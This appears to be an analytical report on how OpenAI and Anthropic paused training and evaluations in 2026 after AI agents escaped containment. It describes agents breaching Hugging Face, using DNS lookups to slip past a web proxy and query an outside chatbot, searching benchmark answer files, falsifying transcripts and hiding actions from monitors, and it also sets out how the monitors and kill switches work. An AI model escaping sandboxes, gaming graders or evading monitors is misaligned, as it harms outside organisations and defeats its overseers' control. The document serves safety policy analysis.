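| Incident | Stage | Release block | Limit on internal use | Training halt | Better isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result posted on GitHub | Evaluation | No | Only if it covered evaluations | No | Yes |
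| Medicare portal | Research task or evaluation | No | Perhaps | Probably not | Yes, if the agent had no live web access |
| Hugging Face | Evaluation, after warnings in training | No | Only if it covered evaluations | Perhaps, if it had begun in May | Yes, if it had withstood the agents |
| Three organizations reached by Claude | Evaluation | No | Only if it covered evaluations | No | Yes |

A release block would not have prevented any of these incidents, because they all began on systems used by the developers or their testing partners. Deciding whether to block a release may even require taking some of this risk, because a company needs test results to judge whether a model is safe to release, and it often turns safeguards off for those tests.

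Limiting who can use a model internally also doesn't prevent the harm it can do during testing. Only a few OpenAI employees used the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and the model carried out its part of the attack during a test.

A training halt doesn't stop evaluations of existing models, and it may lead to more evaluations if the company needs new evidence before it can resume training. OpenAI had to stop the two separately. It stopped the ExploitGym evaluations on 20 July but did not stop all training and use of the research model until 25 July. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint it had missed from the same family.

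However, a halt in late May might have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The research model trained while agents had unauthorized internet access and were exchanging messages, and OpenAI thinks this training probably made the model more likely to set up a message board during the July evaluation. The company could have stopped the affected runs when its staff first noticed the behaviour, and repaired the tasks and the environment before continuing. The trigger for this halt would have had to be what the model had done, which is not the trigger in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

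Stopping evaluations would have been more direct. If OpenAI had stopped the cyber evaluations on 27 June and not resumed them until it had thoroughly tested the isolation, the agents would probably not have reached Hugging Face in July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found suspicious transcripts, but by then the earliest incident was about three months old. A rule that stops work after an incident therefore depends on the company's monitoring to detect incidents promptly. A company that stops testing for long also loses track of whether its models have reached a capability threshold.

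### Whether better engineering would be enough

A developer could reply that these were failures of configuration and isolation, which engineers can fix without halting training. This is largely right for Anthropic's incidents. The company says that checking every internet connection in advance and monitoring the tests in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Fixing such a mistake could take only days.

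OpenAI has made more extensive changes. It now requires high-risk code written by models to run in isolated virtual machines with two independent layers of network controls. A new system monitors models' reasoning and pages staff at any hour for the most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

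That estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI made it afterwards, when it already knew what to look for. Monitoring also depends on accurate records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

An engineering fix is a less convincing answer to the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had already tried one. The company repaired a compromised service and resumed testing, but within about a day agents got back onto the internet through a previously unknown flaw. In September, after OpenAI had begun larger repairs, another agent in training got around its internet restrictions. Researchers say better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem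 is getting harder* (2026). CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

Future models may also be harder to catch. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents METR studied inside AI developers could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected the robustness that agents could plausibly achieve to increase substantially within months. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, who worked on both METR investigations, gave her personal view that the attack was a major warning shot and possibly the last.

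Better isolation could have prevented the outside harm in all four cases, but engineers need time to find out whether it works. Until they do, the company has to either run the model anyway or wait. The safer choice is to pause RL runs and evaluations that give the model tools until testers have tried and failed to break the isolation. A pause in which nobody fixes anything would only postpone the next incident. The case for pausing doesn't extend to pre-training, in which the model takes no actions. A developer would need another reason to stop pre-training, such as weak security for the weights or doubt that it could contain the more capable model that would result.

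## How OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026, and what kept running

OpenAI paused parts of its training in the summer of 2026 and again in September. Anthropic stopped some tests and training environments in the summer, and in November it postponed the start of its next model. Neither company stopped training altogether. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (19 August 2026) listed the precautions both were taking and added, "But neither is stopping." Nearly everything the public knows about these pauses comes from the two companies, including which work they stopped and when they resumed it.

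### OpenAI's summer pause, by type of work

Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, the riskiest use of its models in research. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had restored a more restricted way of executing code "fairly quickly", then examined the remaining workloads one by one to decide which could restart. RL runs with tools also need the model to execute code, so the stoppage probably interrupted much of the company's agent training, although OpenAI doesn't say so.

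Other restrictions followed, each with a different scope.

| Type of work | Restriction | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet | Pause immediately after the breach | Limited code execution returned quickly; other work returned case by case |
| RL on the latest models intended for deployment | Two-week pause | Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls |
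| Work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements | Pause from 7 August | As each workload met the requirements; a significant number still had not on 18 August |
| The largest planned frontier RL run | On hold while OpenAI tested its safeguards on smaller runs | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | On hold | Still on hold on 1 September |

OpenAI's posts don't give exact dates for the two-week pause, but it began after the breach and was over by 18 August.

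Some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements and continued throughout the pause. OpenAI also kept running smaller training runs and evaluations to see how its models behaved before it scaled up again. It moved safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first, which addresses the concern that a pause would delay the training that makes a model safer. OpenAI did not mention stopping pre-training in any of its statements about the summer.

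The two-week pause applied to models intended for deployment, even though an unreleased research model had done most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI had shut that model down separately in July.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. Earlier in the summer, the company had suspended its staff's access to a model built for long tasks, but that limited the use of a finished model rather than training. According to Axios, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said at the Black Hat security conference in early August that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". "Slowing down" is probably the most accurate short description of that summer's events.

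OpenAI's post of 18 August gives two reasons for acting, the breach and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical. But OpenAI told reporters the same day that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. Of the two reasons, only the evidence about Astra could trigger the halt in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own rule for Critical models

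The framework required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI announced on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities, and it designated the model Critical on 1 September.

OpenAI did not stop developing Astra on either 7 August or 1 September. On 7 August, it paused the Astra activities that fell short of its stricter controls and said it took its measures "so that further development of this model happens safely and securely". On 28 August, it restarted its large RL run, apparently to train future versions of Astra. On 1 September, it announced in a single post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

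#### The case that OpenAI complied

On the day it announced that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI specified safeguards including isolated testing environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the weights and monitoring whenever Astra was used as an agent. OpenAI said that from then on, work on Astra continued only where it met the stricter controls. Axios reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework". A total stop would have delayed the alignment training that Astra needed before release.

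OpenAI could also argue that Astra was only possibly Critical until 1 September, and that the framework calls for extra safeguards rather than a halt for models OpenAI expects to reach the threshold. This argument is less convincing, because OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, and it would be strange to be less cautious about the more dangerous threshold.

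#### The case that OpenAI replaced the halt with selective limits

The clause's wording is "halt further development", but Astra's development continued. Fortune describes the framework as having committed OpenAI to pausing development at the threshold to allow time for further safeguards, and many outsiders would have read it the same way.

OpenAI's posts also don't set out a Critical standard. They list kinds of controls, but not how strong each has to be or what evidence would show that it works, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had met the condition for continuing. On 18 August, OpenAI had only "started implementing" the stronger requirements for its research workloads. By then it was also rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, just as the framework's rule applied for the first time.

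The order of events also weakened the clause. OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical only when it was ready to call the safeguards sufficient. The company therefore never formally found Astra to be Critical and its safeguards insufficient at the same time, so the clause never fully applied.

OpenAI probably met the literal terms of the clause, but mainly because the clause requires little more than a written standard. OpenAI's actions are better described as "selective limits" than as a "halt". Those limits may have been the better policy, since they stopped the least secure work and still allowed safety research. But anyone relying on the framework in July would have expected more of the work to stop.

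### The incident of 20 September

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large RL run, an agent in a training run reached the internet despite the company's repairs. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident at length.

The agent's task was to identify who wrote a blog post, using biographical details and clues from the post. OpenAI had given it a stored copy of the web and intended it to have no live access. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent wrote code to query other search engines, but those requests failed. It guessed that the task came from BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether agents can find obscure information. It downloaded the benchmark's questions and scoring script from the stored copy and looked for the answer in them, but did not find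 it.

The agent then tried to contact a public chatbot, but OpenAI's web proxy blocked the request. The training environment could still use the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses, and OpenAI had not filtered those lookups tightly enough. The agent used a public DNS service to forward questions to an outside chatbot. After it extended its waiting time from 6 to 19 seconds, it received the answer "The capital of France is Paris". It sent 18 more questions the same way. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and the other four asked about ways to search the web, fetch pages or open a wider connection.

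The agent never identified the blogger, according to Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine. Exame also reports that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and that a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether to stop it. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

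OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, and asking a chatbot questions is less harmful than breaking into a company's servers. But the incident is hard to blame on a badly designed reward, because OpenAI said the reward signal already penalized this behaviour when the agent did it. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

### What OpenAI stopped in September

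After stopping the affected run, OpenAI decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. "With tool-use" could apply only to inference (running a model to produce output), which would mean OpenAI stopped all training for those models, including pre-training. Business Standard read it this way. The phrase could also apply to all three activities, in which case pre-training could continue because it involves no tools.

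The narrower reading is probably right. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* describes a pause of "certain" activities involving tool use. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that when OpenAI announced the end of the pause, it said it had resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October. OpenAI did not mention pre-training. Because it specified internal inference, customers could presumably keep using models it had already released.

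OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, apparently counting from the incident. It decided on the wider pause after that, by 25 September at the latest. Most of the work may therefore have stopped for less time, possibly as little as six days.

Some agents had to keep running so that OpenAI could test its repairs. The company had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments, and its researchers helped them with code and hints. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and misconfigurations in OpenAI's own services. They could use these to get out of their sandboxes, move between systems, reach the internet and communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

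These findings are the best argument for the September pause. OpenAI had already tested and strengthened the same research environments in the summer, yet the new tests still revealed several ways out. If OpenAI had only closed the DNS gap and resumed training the next day, agents might have found the others.

OpenAI also reported that it found no route to the internet that an agent could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the company's monitors. This does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, and OpenAI accepts that future models may find new ones. The research systems keep some connections they need to operate, so their isolation depends on software and network controls rather than physical separation.

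### What Anthropic stopped

In mid-August, Anthropic held that its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios. Anthropic had already stopped its cyber evaluations in July.

On 31 August, Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. An RL environment is the set of tasks, tools and graders with which a model trains. Pausing only some environments lets a company continue RL in those where the model has less opportunity to cause harm. Anthropic's pause was more selective than OpenAI's, which covered RL on all its latest models intended for deployment, but it was the same kind of precaution. If Anthropic's pause was in effect on 19 August, the company had paused some of its own RL when it said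 that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary.

At the end of November, Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks, which was longer than either pause for which OpenAI gave a length. It was also the only one of these pauses that explicitly covered pre-training. Anthropic could presumably continue RL on its existing models during the delay.

### Safety cases, stage reviews and a central switch

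OpenAI has since introduced procedures that should make it easier to see when work has to stop, and to stop it.

#### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI already had a safety case for the September run, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the first assumption, though monitoring did detect the attempt. Written assumptions give a company a clear reason to stop if one proves false, because the argument for continuing the run no longer holds, whatever capability threshold the model has reached.

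About a week after the incident, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in RL training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should remove tasks that reward cheating, penalize models that exploit their environment, and set limits on how often a model may recognize that it is being tested.
- **Containment.** They should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes and every service the model could reach, using checkpoints from the training run, and store records of the agents' actions where nobody can alter them.
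- **Monitoring.** They should watch runs live, alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

Monitors read the model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, so OpenAI recommends against showing that reasoning to the automated graders that score the model. A model that lost points for admitting to a bad intention might learn to stop writing it down, leaving monitors with less evidence.

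The guidelines cover only RL training, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. But The Insider, a Russian-language news outlet, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety justification. At least part of the practice therefore seems mandatory inside OpenAI.

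#### Reviews between stages

On 18 November, OpenAI described a system of safety reviews in which the safeguards change as a model moves from research to internal and then external deployment, because the model gains access to more systems. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, since it doesn't yet know how well the model will behave. Once employees start using the model, they can give it access to more of the internet, to Slack, and to the company's code and infrastructure, according to IT Home, a Chinese technology site. OpenAI then has to rely more on the model's alignment, live monitoring and limits built into its systems. OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

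OpenAI says only that its Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, "may" review decisions about moving a model to the next stage. It is therefore unclear who can refuse to let a model advance, or whether a failed review would also stop training.

#### Control Room

To stop research work faster, OpenAI built a central service called Control Room. Each research job has its own ID, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room for permission before producing output. If someone has stopped the job, Control Room denies permission. The job can't bypass this check because it runs outside the job. NDTV quotes OpenAI as saying that a stop takes at most 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the system briefly caches permissions to handle the volume of requests, and OpenAI wants to reduce it to zero.

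The Insider adds that the monitor, itself a model, can order a stop. If Control Room fails or an attacker disables it, all requests to frontier research models stop until it recovers. OpenAI loses some working time whenever the service breaks down, but an agent can't escape control by crashing it.

Control Room would have fixed only part of what went wrong in September. It lets staff stop a run quickly once someone has decided to, but the staff were unsure whether to stop the run at all. A rule OpenAI had announced in August addresses that hesitation more directly. Under that rule, staff should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. They still took two and a half hours to stop the run in September.

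### What monitoring and the pauses cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, not to the company's total computing power, and the percentage varies widely between workloads. If monitored inference made up half of the computation in a training run, for example, monitoring would add about 10% to the run's compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* cites a spokesperson who said the 20% figure reflects internal research.

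Over a year, monitoring may use more computing power than the pauses left idle. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, and the two pauses together lasted at most 25 days, or about 7%. OpenAI can also use paused chips for other work, but monitoring takes computing power for as long as the models run. However, OpenAI can buy more chips to make up for monitoring, but it can't recover time lost to a pause. It says the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it hasn't published a figure for the cost or said how much later its models appeared.

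A pause can also be compared with how long a leading model typically stays ahead. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines benchmark results into an index of model capabilities. If the median leading model stays at the top of that index for about seven weeks, a two-week pause uses up more than a quarter of a typical lead, and Anthropic's six-week delay uses up most of one. By that measure, these were serious sacrifices for companies in close competition.

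The comparison can't show how far the pauses set either company back. How long a model stays at the top depends partly on when rivals release theirs. The index ranks models that outsiders can test, while the pauses affected models still in training, and much of the other work on those models continued. Two weeks without one kind of RL could delay a release by more than two weeks if other teams had to wait for the results, or by less if they used the time for something else. OpenAI still began releasing Astra on 3 September, and outsiders don't know when it would have done so without the pause.

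### How much safer the paused work became

OpenAI reported improvements in Astra at the end of the summer pause. It built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face breach, and planted fake targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the fake targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to get around its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol.

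These results suggest that Astra was better behaved than Sol, but they don't measure the effect of the pause. OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running alignment projects, some of which began with changes to pre-training. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better in it than elsewhere, so OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking how often this happens.

The evidence for better monitoring is stronger. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack and estimated that the new system would have caught it. In the replay, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox, according to Business Today. The incident on 20 September was a better test because it was real. The system flagged it quickly, but isolation and the procedure for stopping a run both failed.

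Outside researchers have checked only parts of this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents since July, which suggests that the public knows the details of only a small share of the incidents.

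More independent evidence should come from four outside assessors that signed agreements with OpenAI in November. They will get access to material such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will send a team of six for four months to assess, among other things, whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developers and whether monitors could detect such reasoning.

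In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September promise to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish something it learned only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.
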